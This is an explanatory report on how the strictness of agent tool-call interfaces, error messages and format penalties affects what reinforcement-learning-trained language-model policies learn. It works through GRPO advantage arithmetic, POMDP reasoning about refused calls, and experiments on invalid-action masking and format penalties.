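# How interface strictness in agent environments shapes what policies learn

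## How an agent's tool calls are read, refused and rewarded

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as search a database, edit a file or book a flight. The model produces only text. Other software reads that text, checks whether it is a valid request and, if so, runs the tool and returns the result. Interface strictness is how closely a request must match the expected form for that software to accept it. Some interfaces reject a request that has one extra field, while others remove the field without reporting an error and run the request.

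A refused tool call is mostly an inconvenience once a model is finished, but it matters more during training. Developers train agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed, and a refused call can decide whether an attempt succeeds. The interface's rules therefore help determine which behaviour is rewarded, even if nobody chose them with learning in mind. The way calls are handled and rewarded gives reason to suspect that badly chosen rules teach agents bad habits, but whether they do is an empirical question.

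### From text to tool and back

Before a task starts, the harness (the software between the model and its tools) adds a description of each available tool, called a tool schema, to the model's prompt. The schema gives the tool's name, its fields and the values they may take. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions are in a syntax the model was trained on. The model then writes tokens, the word fragments that make up its text. Some of these may form a tool call, which consists of an opening marker, the tool's name and its arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values.

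A parser either turns the agent's text into a tool call or refuses it. A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, can prevent the parser from producing a call. A call that parses can still fail the schema check because a field is missing, has the wrong type or is not in the schema. Both count as invalid calls, whatever the agent intended, and the tool does not run.

A valid call can still fail inside the tool, for instance because a server is down. In its guide *Handle tool calls*, Anthropic tells programmers to report invalid calls and failures inside the tool in the same way, as a tool result with an error flag and some text. The agent can then distinguish a bad argument from a server outage only by reading that text. If the text is vague, different faults look the same to the agent, which is called aliasing.

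The harness adds the result to the conversation and the model writes again. In the training loop described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, this repeats until the model stops calling tools or reaches a length limit. One complete attempt is called a rollout. When it ends, a grader scores it, and the grader may be a program or another model. In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain give a typical example in which the agent must repair code in a repository with a failing test, and the grader runs the tests. The environment in this example is everything the agent acts on, from the files and tools to the error messages and the grader.

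Suppose the failing test concerns an invoice program that forgets to multiply by quantity. The agent finds the faulty line and sends this to the file-edit tool:

```json
{
  "path": "invoice.py",
  "old_text": "total = price",
  "new_text": "total = price * quantity",
  "match_case": true
}
```

The old and new text are right, but `match_case` is made up, since the schema has only the first three fields. The call may still be valid. JSON Schema's *object* explains that the common standard allows extra fields by default, and a tool's author has to set `additionalProperties` to false to make them an error. So if two edit tools have identical fields, one can accept this call and the other reject it. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes newer Claude models making this kind of mistake, adding invented fields to otherwise correct edits.

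### How scores change the policy

A policy is the learned rule a model uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. In a language model, the policy gives a probability for every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples rollouts, collects their scores, and changes the model's weights to make tokens from high-scoring rollouts more likely and tokens from low-scoring ones less likely.

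"High" needs a standard of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets one by running the same task several times. For a group of $G$ rollouts with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of a rollout's tokens when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, while another term in the objective keeps the policy near a reference copy of the model. If two rollouts out of eight score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually needs far more samples per prompt than older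 methods because it judges each attempt against the others for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples for each question.

In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages the clever diagnosis, the stray field and the closing message together. It can single out the field only by comparing rollouts that contain it with rollouts that don't. Finer scoring is possible. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step, and leehanchung's survey of training environments, *The Training Grounds*, describes systems that score each turn.

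If all rollouts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. For this reason, several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A parser that refuses every attempt makes a solvable task look impossible and removes the training signal.

Training also updates the model only on tokens it wrote itself. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that tool responses stay in the conversation, but the trainer leaves them out of the update because the policy did not generate them. An error message can therefore influence what the model writes next, but the model is not trained to write the message itself.

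Supervised training on recorded trajectories raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in a good attempt. It uses no score; in the terms of *DeepSeekMath*, each token has weight 1. Barber and Denain point out that one good trajectory is enough, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different outcomes. But supervised training doesn't compare attempts, so it also reinforces any mistakes left in the recording. If the recording contains a stray field that a harness cleaned up, the model learns to write the field. If it contains a refused call followed by a corrected one, the model learns both unless someone cuts the mistake out.

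### Three choices that "strict" runs together

People call an interface strict when it refuses many tool calls, gives little explanation for a refusal, or heavily penalizes the agent for one. An engineer can change any of these without changing the others.

Interface strictness here means only which tool calls the interface accepts. One parser accepts only the number 2, another also accepts the string "2", and a third accepts `old_string` as a probable match for `old_text`.

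Interfaces differ in what a refusal explains and in whether the explanation reaches the model at all. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, *Errors* describes a tool error as one that the model reads and can recover from, and a protocol error as one that never reaches the model. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal since adopted into the standard, argued for reporting bad arguments as tool errors instead of protocol errors. The change does not affect which calls the interface accepts. In the proposal's example, an agent tries to book a flight for a date in the past. Before the change, the server returned "Invalid params" and the model got no reason. After it, the model reads that the date must be in the future, along with today's date.

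In Thinking Machines' Tinker library, *build_agent_tool_env* has one setting for the reward after unreadable output and another for whether the rollout ends there, which it does by default. An alternative rule stops the rollout if the output's basic framing is broken, but sends a corrective message after an unreadable tool call and lets the agent try again. Prime Intellect's similar library also keeps the wording of errors separate from the list of errors that stop a rollout.

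A refused call can also set an agent back without carrying a penalty. Thinking Machines' environment allows five turns by default, so each refused call uses up one of them.

An explicit format penalty reduces the reward for wrong form, whether or not the agent solved the task. Under GRPO, the effect of a fixed penalty depends on the other scores in the group. If all eight rollouts solve the invoice task but four lose 0.1 for the stray field, the scores are 1.0 and 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if those four had scored zero. If one of the penalised rollouts instead fails the task and scores zero, the standard deviation rises to about 0.32, and the gap in advantage between clean and penalised successes shrinks from 2 to about 0.3.

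### One stray field under four interfaces

Take eight rollouts that all find the faulty line and write the correct replacement, four of them with `match_case` attached.

If the harness returns only "invalid call" and ends the rollout with a score of zero, the short message does no harm to learning, because the model never gets to act on it. Suppose four of eight rollouts include the rejected field, and the field is the only systematic difference between them and the other four. After normalization, the four with the field receive −1 and the others receive +1, so training discourages the field. If all eight include it, every normalized score is zero and the policy doesn't change.

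If the rollout continues, the two-word error doesn't tell the model whether the fault lay in the field, the path or a bracket. A careful model could find the fault by comparing its call with the schema, which is still in the prompt, but it could also just write the call again. If each new attempt had an independent one-in-two chance of including the field, at least one of three attempts would succeed seven times out of eight. Reinforcement learning would therefore strengthen retrying, along with any detour that happened to succeed, such as rewriting the whole file through a command line.

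If the refusal names the offending field and lists the permitted ones, the model can delete `match_case` and leave the rest alone. Rollouts with this correction succeed, so training can reinforce reading an error and acting on it. However, there is less pressure to get the call right the first time. If the whole rollout gets one score and the extra turn carries no penalty, a corrected call gets the same reward as one that was right at first, so the model may keep including the field in its first attempts. The rewards differ only if the refusal is penalized, either explicitly or through the turn limit.

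Silent repair removes the refusal. The harness drops the field, runs the edit and reports success, so the model gets the same response as it would after a correct call. All eight rollouts score 1, so no update follows. If a few fail for an unrelated reason, the successful ones get a positive advantage, which also applies to any stray fields in them. Clean successes get the same advantage, so on average training makes the field neither more nor less common, though chance can make it more common. The repair does not clean the training data. In the procedure Hugging Face recommends, the parsed call is used only to route the request, and the trainer updates on the model's original tokens, including `match_case`. If the trainer used the repaired call instead, it would update on text the policy never produced, which Hugging Face treats as a bug.

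Constrained decoding acts earlier than any of these. While the model writes, the sampler blocks every token that would break the schema. Once the agent has closed the string for `new_text`, all three permitted fields are present, so the sampler blocks a comma and allows only the closing brace. Anthropic, in *Strict tool use*, and OpenAI, in its guide, both call this feature "strict", which is unfortunate because such an interface has no malformed calls to refuse.

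The model's context contains a clean call and its result. The effect of training depends on when the trainer computes probabilities. If it computes them after the blocking, the brace is already practically certain, so no update can make it more likely. If it computes them before, successful rollouts raise the brace's probability and failed ones lower it, but these changes largely cancel because advantages within a group sum to zero. Either way, the underlying probability of the stray field may survive, and the field may reappear when the constraint is switched off.

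Constraining the format of a tool call also cannot catch errors in its content. A date in the past can match the required pattern, and an `old_text` that appears nowhere in the file satisfies the edit schema. The environment will still refuse some calls, so the wording of its refusals still matters.

### The grader has a parser too

The grading at the end of a rollout can be just as strict. In the usual set-up for mathematics, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if a check finds the answer equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. If the check requires an exact text match, it can produce false negatives, which are correct answers marked wrong, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2".

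In the invoice task, the tests check the file itself, so the agent's phrasing hardly matters. But if the grader also requires the result to appear between particular tags in the final message, an agent that repairs the program and reports the fix in plain English scores zero. This is harsher than a refused tool call because the rollout is already over, so the agent gets no error message and no second attempt. Under GRPO, the negative advantage applies to every token of a correct solution.

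### Three hypotheses

Blind retrying means repeating a failed call, unchanged or with arbitrary changes, without using the reason for the failure. Going by the arithmetic above, training could reinforce it when refusals include little explanation, carry little penalty and let the rollout continue. If so, a model trained with bare refusals should retry blindly more often than the same model trained with messages that identify the fault. Counting retries in a finished model cannot show whether training caused them, because the model may have had the habit before training.

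Tool avoidance, which is not using a tool where a valid call would have helped, would come from refusals. If calls to the edit tool often end in zero reward while guessing or a workaround sometimes scores, the comparison within the group favours attempts that avoid the tool. The effect should appear mainly on tasks that can be solved another way, because avoidance never scores on tasks that require the tool.

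The remaining hypothesis is that policies learn habits that fail on other interfaces, which leniency could cause as easily as strictness. If a harness silently repairs calls, the policy may keep sending `match_case` until a stricter harness refuses it. If an interface accepts only one fixed schema, the policy may become tied to its field names and make errors with an edit tool that uses `old_string` instead of `old_text`. Testing this requires training models on different interfaces and measuring their errors on another. If those errors do not depend on the training interface, the hypothesis is wrong.

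## Theory of what an agent can infer from a refused call

Whether a refusal leads to a good habit or a bad one depends partly on what the agent can infer from it. An agent that gets back only the word "Error" has to guess whether to change the call, send it again or give up. A standard model from decision theory, filled in with a few made-up numbers, shows when retrying a call or avoiding a tool yields the most reward, but it does not show that a real training run will find that behaviour.

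### Hidden states, beliefs and information states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$
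- a reward function $R(s,a)$
- a set of observations $\Omega$
- an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$

For a tool-using agent, the hidden state includes whether the server is up and which fields the parser accepts. The actions are its calls and messages, and the observations are the results it receives.

Since the agent can't see the state, the best it can have is a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

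$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to 1. A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the agent's past would add to what it knows about the current state. But computing it requires $T$ and $O$, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have.

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, work with a more general idea. An information state is a summary $Z_t$ of the history $H_t$, the record of all past observations and actions, that satisfies

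$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid H_t, A_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid Z_t, A_t]$$

$$\Pr(Z_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) = \Pr(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t)$$

An information state is a summary that predicts the reward of each action and its own next value as well as the full history does. A belief qualifies, and so, trivially, does the whole history. A model with the entire conversation in its context therefore always has an information state, but it can lose it if the harness deletes old messages. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that a fixed window of recent observations and actions does not always meet the two conditions. For example, if the refusal that named the bad field has dropped out of the window, the agent may send that field again.

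Subramanian and colleagues prove that using a summary that nearly meets the conditions loses only a bounded amount of reward compared with the best policy that uses the full history. But the full history may contain very little information about why a call failed. If the tool returned only "Error", even an agent that remembers the whole conversation can't infer what went wrong.

### One message for three faults

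Suppose a tool returns only "Error", and the cause is a malformed argument with probability 0.5, an outage with probability 0.3 and a missing permission with probability 0.2. The agent should fix a malformed argument, retry after an outage, and stop and tell the user about a missing permission. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors in much the same way. Its examples are an edit that fails because `old_string` is empty, a server that returns HTTP 503, and a data service that returns HTTP 403 because the request lacks a token.

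An agent that always responds to "Error" in the same way does best by trying to fix the argument, and it is right half the time. Three distinct messages would allow the right response every time. In general, for faults $f$ and messages $m$, the largest possible share of right responses is

$$\sum_m \max_f \Pr(f,m)$$

Error messages can help even if they don't distinguish every cause of refusal. If one message covers malformed arguments and another covers everything else, the share rises to 0.8, because the agent can fix every malformed call and retry in all other cases. A message that singles out missing permissions raises it only to 0.7.

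This formula counts every wrong response as equally bad, and it assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and can carry out the fix. Woo and colleagues describe ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, where the right response depends on the context even if the message is exact. They also found that the same error text can lead a model to different actions depending on where it appears in the conversation, so a clear message doesn't guarantee the right response.

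The limit of one half applies only if the agent relies on the message alone. Usually it can also compare its call with the schema. Suppose this check catches nine in ten malformed calls and never flags a well-formed one. If the check finds a fault, the agent fixes it. If the check finds none, the probability of a malformed argument falls from 0.5 to 0.09, an outage becomes the most likely cause at 0.55, and the agent should retry. The agent now responds correctly 75% of the time, with no change to the message. Aliasing is therefore most harmful for faults that the agent can't check, such as an outage or a rule missing from the schema.

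Memory matters as well. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) includes a proof with two hidden states that look identical to the agent. In state 1a, action A earns $R$ and moves the agent to state 1b, while action B loses $R$ and leaves it in place. In state 1b the effects are reversed. An agent that could see the state would earn $R$ at every step. A memoryless agent that always picks the same action earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every later step. One that picks at random earns zero on average. Alternating between A and B loses $R$ at most once and then earns $R$ at every later step, but the agent has to remember its last action.

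Because $R$ can be any size, Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. That conclusion doesn't hold for rollouts scored between 0 and 1, where the loss can't exceed 1, and a language model that can see its conversation is not memoryless. The loop can still occur, though, because an agent that maps "Error" to one fixed action will repeat that action for as long as the error lasts.

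### When a retry is a sensible experiment

In a POMDP, any action can both change the world and provide information about it, and Kaelbling and colleagues do not formally distinguish between the two purposes. For example, retrying a refused call may succeed, but if it fails, the failure is evidence against an outage.

Suppose an outage clears before the next call with probability 0.6, while malformed arguments and missing permissions persist. With the probabilities above, an identical call succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the agent instead changes the argument and guesses the right fix one time in three, the call succeeds with probability 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. Retrying is therefore slightly better, assuming that a guessed change to a correct call makes it fail.

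If the retry fails, the probability of an outage falls to 0.15 and that of a malformed argument rises to 0.61, by Bayes' rule. Another identical call would succeed with probability 0.09, and a call with a guessed change with probability 0.20. One retry was reasonable, but the agent should now change the call.

More informative error messages can justify more retries or none. If the message identifies an outage, a failed retry is no longer evidence of some other fault. Each attempt still has a 0.6 chance of success, so at least one of three attempts succeeds 94% of the time. If the message identifies a schema error, an identical call will fail the same check, so retrying it is useless. The number of repeated calls is therefore a poor measure of blind retrying unless the experimenter also knows which fault caused each failure.

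Even a retry that provides information may not be worth making. Kaelbling and colleagues note that gathering information is worthwhile only when its value exceeds what the agent gives up to get it. Under a turn limit, every retry takes a turn that the agent could have used for a repair.

The arithmetic also assumes that the failed call changed nothing. That is true if the parser refused the call, because the tool never ran, but it may be false if the error came from inside the tool. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout, so a retry can repeat the action. Its remedy is a wrapper that checks whether the intended result already exists before retrying. If the environment returns the same "Error" for parser refusals and timeouts, the agent can't tell from the message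 which calls are safe to retry.

### When avoiding the tool pays

Let $p$ be the probability that a call is valid, $s$ the probability of solving the task after a valid call, and $q$ the probability of solving it without the tool. A solved task scores 1, and each invalid call costs a penalty $c$. One attempt with the tool then returns $ps - (1-p)c$ on average, and avoiding the tool returns $q$. The tool pays only if

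$$p > \frac{q+c}{s+c}$$

With $q = 0.4$ and $s = 0.9$, the threshold is 0.44 without a penalty and 0.64 with a penalty of 0.5. An agent whose calls are valid half the time should use the tool in the first case and avoid it in the second.

Now allow two calls, after which the episode ends. If the second call is valid with probability $p'$, the expected return is

$$ps - (1-p)c + (1-p)\,[\,p's - (1-p')c\,]$$

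Suppose an informative refusal raises the validity of the next call from 0.5 to 0.9, while an uninformative one leaves it at 0.5.

| | Informative refusal | Uninformative refusal | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.40 |
| Penalty of 0.5 per invalid call | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Avoidance is better only when the penalty applies and the refusal is uninformative. With the penalty, the opening call alone returns 0.20, against 0.40 for avoidance, so it is worth making only if a refusal would greatly improve the next call. Calling and avoidance break even at a penalty of 0.37 when the refusal is uninformative and 0.83 when it is informative, so the wording of the error determines which is better only when the penalty is between those values.

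The uninformative column may overstate the return, because it treats the second call as an independent draw with the same chance of success as the first. If the agent repeats the exact call that the parser refused, $p'$ is zero, and the return falls to 0.45 without the penalty and −0.05 with it.

The 0.30 also assumes that the agent cannot return to the other method. If it can abandon the tool after one refusal and solve the task the other way, the return is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40, the same as never calling. Any higher penalty would still favour avoidance, but an environment with a fallback can tolerate a harsher penalty than one that ends the episode.

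### Why avoidance can outlast its cause

These calculations hold $p$ at 0.5, although practice might raise it. If training raised it to 0.9, a single call would earn 0.76 on average even with the penalty, almost twice what avoiding the tool earns. But training compares only rollouts from the current policy. With a penalty and uninformative refusals, the rollouts that avoid the tool score higher on average, so training makes calls rarer. Once only 1% of rollouts include a call, 92% of groups of eight include none, and those groups provide no practice at calling.

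Denrell and March (2001) described the same pattern in people and organisations in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and called it the hot stove effect. Learners repeat what has worked, so an option that looked worse than it was gets few further trials, and the mistake goes uncorrected. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proved that this bias can arise even when learners don't avoid the option completely. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. It then draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.14 rather than zero, and about 59% of final averages are negative.

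GRPO keeps no running estimate of a tool's value, so Denrell's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. In both cases, though, past results determine how much new data the learner collects. An agent that stops calling a tool has an extra problem, because it also stops getting better at calling it.

Work on models that reason about images partly supports this account. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes a "learning trap" in which a model's early attempts at visual operations often fail and bring more negative feedback than reasoning in text, so the model falls back on text. Its remedy is a bonus for attempting the operations, especially on questions where the model has rarely tried them. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per sample. A model first trained with a reward for tool use made about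 three to five calls per sample, even though the later stage had no tool bonus. Neither result isolates the effect of refused calls, and a model may also ignore a tool because the tool doesn't help much.

Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise adaptation protects good options from early rejection, but also keeps learners using bad ones. A similar problem appeared in the tool-supervision experiments, where the model made many redundant calls when every call earned a reward regardless of its use.

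Tasks that require the tool may be an easier safeguard. With $q = 0$ and a penalty of 0.5, the threshold for a single attempt falls to 0.36, so an agent whose calls are valid half the time does better by calling the tool and keeps getting practice. An agent below that threshold earns the most by doing nothing.

### Groups with nothing to compare

A policy that keeps calling can still learn little if it almost never succeeds, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of rollouts with equal scores. With a 5% success rate and eight independent rollouts per group, all eight fail in about 66% of groups ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$). Those groups provide no signal if all failures score the same.

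A strict interface can give a capable agent a very low success rate. Suppose a task needs four valid calls, each call is valid half the time, and any refusal ends the rollout. Only 6% of rollouts get through all four calls. If the agent solves the task in 80% of those, its success rate is 5%. An interface that accepted the same calls would raise the success rate to 80%. In groups of eight rollouts, only 17% of groups would then have equal scores, because all eight rollouts succeeded.

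The 66% figure assumes that every task has the same success rate. If some tasks are harder than others and the average is still 5%, the share of groups without a success is higher. In the extreme case, the agent always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, and no group provides a signal. Larger groups help when success is rare but possible. With 64 rollouts at a 5% success rate, only about 4% of groups have no success.

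Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups of eight rollouts give no training signal once the success rate falls below 8.3%. They used reinforcement learning to train versions of a small coding model that had already received different amounts of supervised training. The version with the most supervised training started with the highest success rate, 18.7%, but ended up the worst. At its peak it solved 48% of test problems within ten tries, against 81% for the version with the least. In one run its single-try success rate fell to 2%, at which 85% of groups of eight would contain no success. Aphale and Liu attribute the collapse to a cycle in which uniform rollouts remove the signal and the policy then gets worse. The lost signal explains the weak recovery better than the initial fall, because the model started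 well above 8.3% and a group with equal scores leaves the policy unchanged.

A high share of wasted groups can have causes other than a strict interface. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of tool-calling prompts gave a useful signal, but every rollout succeeded on many of the others. The paper's solution was to skip prompts that the model had recently solved every time. Problems on which every rollout fails are more worrying. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of such problems and relative performance across training checkpoints, although a weak model would produce that correlation even if the lost signal did no harm.

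*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several ways to recover a signal, including sampling again to replace groups with equal scores and calculating advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. Replacing groups makes training more efficient, but it also removes the tasks on which a parser refuses every attempt, and an engineer would need to see those tasks to find the fault.

A format penalty restores a signal too, but possibly the wrong one. Suppose all eight rollouts fail the task, six after one refused call and two without calling the tool. With a penalty of 0.5, the six score −0.5 and the two score 0. After normalization, their advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, respectively. A smaller penalty would give the same advantages. The update discourages invalid calls, but in this group it can only reinforce not calling the tool. If one rollout had made a valid call and still failed, it would have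 received the same positive advantage as the rollouts that didn't call the tool.

### Rules that fit the same rewards

Even a clear signal may not determine which rule the policy learns. Suppose every training task offers an edit tool that rejects the field `match_case`, along with a command line that can make the same edits. A policy can earn full reward by treating the tool as useless and using the command line, by avoiding that field name, or by following whatever the schema lists. These three rules would earn different rewards in other environments.

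| Rule | Training environment | No command line | New edit tool requires `match_case` |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This tool is useless" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "This field name fails" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the schema | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table assumes that the policy carries out each rule perfectly and that using the command line adds no penalty. A penalty for extra turns, or an occasional command-line failure, would make the rules earn different rewards during training. Otherwise they earn the same reward, and which rule the policy learns depends on the starting model's tendencies and on which rollouts the trainer happened to sample.

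Research on goal misgeneralization has studied the same ambiguity in agents' goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) notes that several goals can be consistent with a model's behaviour in training, and that a capable model may pursue an unintended one elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the problem to features that correlate with reward in training but not outside it. The rules in the table are a milder case because they concern how to use a tool, not what to aim for, so a policy that avoids the edit tool still tries to fix the invoice.

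The ambiguity also covers how a policy reacts to failure. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, trained an agent to label pictures of clothing. The agent lost 1 point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right. On a new picture, it either gave the correct label at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step. The researchers compared it with a version that guessed at random after a mistake and another that worked down its list of likely labels. All three did equally well in training, but both alternatives did better on new pictures. An agent that has learned the training labels rarely makes mistakes in training, so its reaction to them hardly affects its reward.

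That agent saw only the picture and had no record of its earlier guesses. A language model sees the refusal in its conversation and can respond to it, so it need not repeat itself endlessly as that agent did. But its training can have the same gap. If a policy has learned to send only valid calls, or if silent repair or constrained decoding has kept refusals out of its rollouts, no reward has depended on how it handles a refusal. When a stricter interface does refuse a call, the policy's response will come from what it learned before that training.

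## Training experiments that penalise malformed actions

In theory, a large enough penalty for invalid calls makes never calling the tool the best policy. Whether training produces that policy depends on how often the agent's calls fail at the start, how much reward it can get without calling the tool, and what else it is rewarded for. Games also have invalid actions, and researchers encountered this problem in game-playing agents before language models used tools. The game experiments are much simpler than agent training, but they vary the size of the penalty directly, which few language-model experiments do.

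### Invalid moves in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to gather resources in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. An agent earns 1 point when its worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to base. For each action, the agent chooses a unit by its square on the map, an action type and details such as a direction. It can choose any square, but usually only two hold units that can act. A random choice of square is therefore valid one time in eight on a 4×4 map and about one time in 290 on a 24×24 map.

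Some agents lost a fixed 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. Others had a mask, which reduced the probability of an invalid choice to almost zero before the agent picked. The mask covered only which unit acted and which target it attacked, so other parts of these agents' actions could still be invalid. The table gives average returns over four training runs, excluding the penalties. A return of 40 counted as solving the task.

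| Map | Penalty 1 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.01 | No penalty | Mask | Mask in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 40 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40 | 17.37 |

On the smallest map, agents penalised 1 point for each invalid choice of unit stopped making invalid choices but also earned no reward. An agent that picks units at random makes about 175 invalid choices in a 200-step game, so it loses 175 points at the largest penalty, 17.5 at a penalty of 0.1 and 1.75 at 0.01. Harvesting can't make up for a loss of 175, but the agent can avoid the loss by naming a valid unit and choosing the "do nothing" action. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents also made almost no invalid choices, and they still reached a reward of 40. The average reward of exactly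 30 at a penalty of 0.1 would fit three runs that solved the task and one that earned nothing, so the result at that penalty may have been partly luck.

On the larger maps, the penalty can't be the main problem, because agents without one did about as badly, spending more than 180 of their 200 steps on invalid units. Most penalized agents stopped naming invalid units, but they had probably seen too little reward to learn what to do instead. Agents with a mask found their first reward within 0.08% of the training time, while the others needed between 0.4% and 3.4% on these maps.

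When the researchers removed the mask after training, the return fell by 16% on the smallest map and by 57% on the two largest. The agents went back to selecting invalid units, between 64 and 165 times a game. They still earned far more than any penalized agent on the larger maps, so they had learned how to harvest, but they had relied on the mask to rule out units they couldn't use.

The agent gets no training against a masked action because the update leaves that action's score unchanged. Suppose four actions are equally likely, the mask blocks the third, and the agent picks the first and earns 1 point. The update raises the score of the first action by 0.67 and lowers the second and fourth by 0.33 each, in units of the learning rate, while the third stays the same.

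Huang and Ontañón also tried a version in which the mask limits what the agent can pick but the trainer computes probabilities without it. In the same example, the changes are +0.75 for the first action and −0.25 for each of the others, including the blocked one. Constrained decoding in a language model involves the same choice of whether to compute probabilities before or after applying the mask. In the game, agents trained this way achieved returns between 38.5 and 59.6, but their policies changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, they took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for ordinary masking. Huang and Ontañón did not test these agents with the mask removed, so it is unknown whether they would have coped better.

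A mask also requires someone to know the valid actions in advance, and that list is hard to write for games played in natural language. For such games, Huang and Ontañón cite Zahavy and colleagues (2018), who trained a separate network to predict from the game's rejections which actions to rule out. This gives the agent a mask without hand-written rules, although a wrong prediction could rule out an action that works.

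Language models start out better than these agents, which began by choosing at random. With a penalty of 1 per malformed call, a model that gets 95% of its calls right would lose an average of half a point over ten calls, compared with 175 points in the game. That is still a large loss if solving the task earns only 1 point.

### Penalties for failed code and wrong formats

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *TORL*, trained language models to solve competition mathematics using a code interpreter. They started from base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and gave each answer 1 point if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. In one variant of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers containing code that failed to run lost 0.5 points.

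The penalty did not improve accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have encouraged code too simple to solve the problem, but this is conjecture, since they report accuracy curves for the variant but no measure of how simple its code was. Alternatively, the penalty may have been redundant. In their main runs, without the penalty, the share of answers with code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 training steps, and the share of code that ran without errors also rose. Correct answers contained working code more often than wrong ones, so rewarding correct answers already favoured working code.

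The size of the penalty also matters. A right answer with failed code scored 0.5, while a wrong answer without code scored −1. If the scores are rescaled so that a wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets 1, the penalty is only 0.25. A penalty this small would favour avoiding code mainly on problems where code helped little or often failed.

Failed code put the model at a disadvantage even without the penalty, because by default the model could run code only once per answer and then had to finish in text. The model still used code more as training went on. So failed calls alone do not necessarily teach a model to avoid tools, at least when a working call helps a lot and the model is getting better at making them.

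The harness returned only the last line of each error, such as `NameError: name 'a' is not defined`, because the rest was mostly irrelevant file paths. Li and colleagues expected these messages to help the model write better code on later attempts. They did not vary the message while keeping the reward the same, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the reward.

Penalties for the format of the final answer did more visible damage. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained base models on mathematics without tools. They usually gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but in a comparison they also gave −1 to any answer that broke the required format, for example by not putting the result in a LaTeX box. Llama-3.1-8B, which struggled with the format, wrote longer and longer answers without getting more of them right,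 and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy fell later in training and its reasoning became much shorter.

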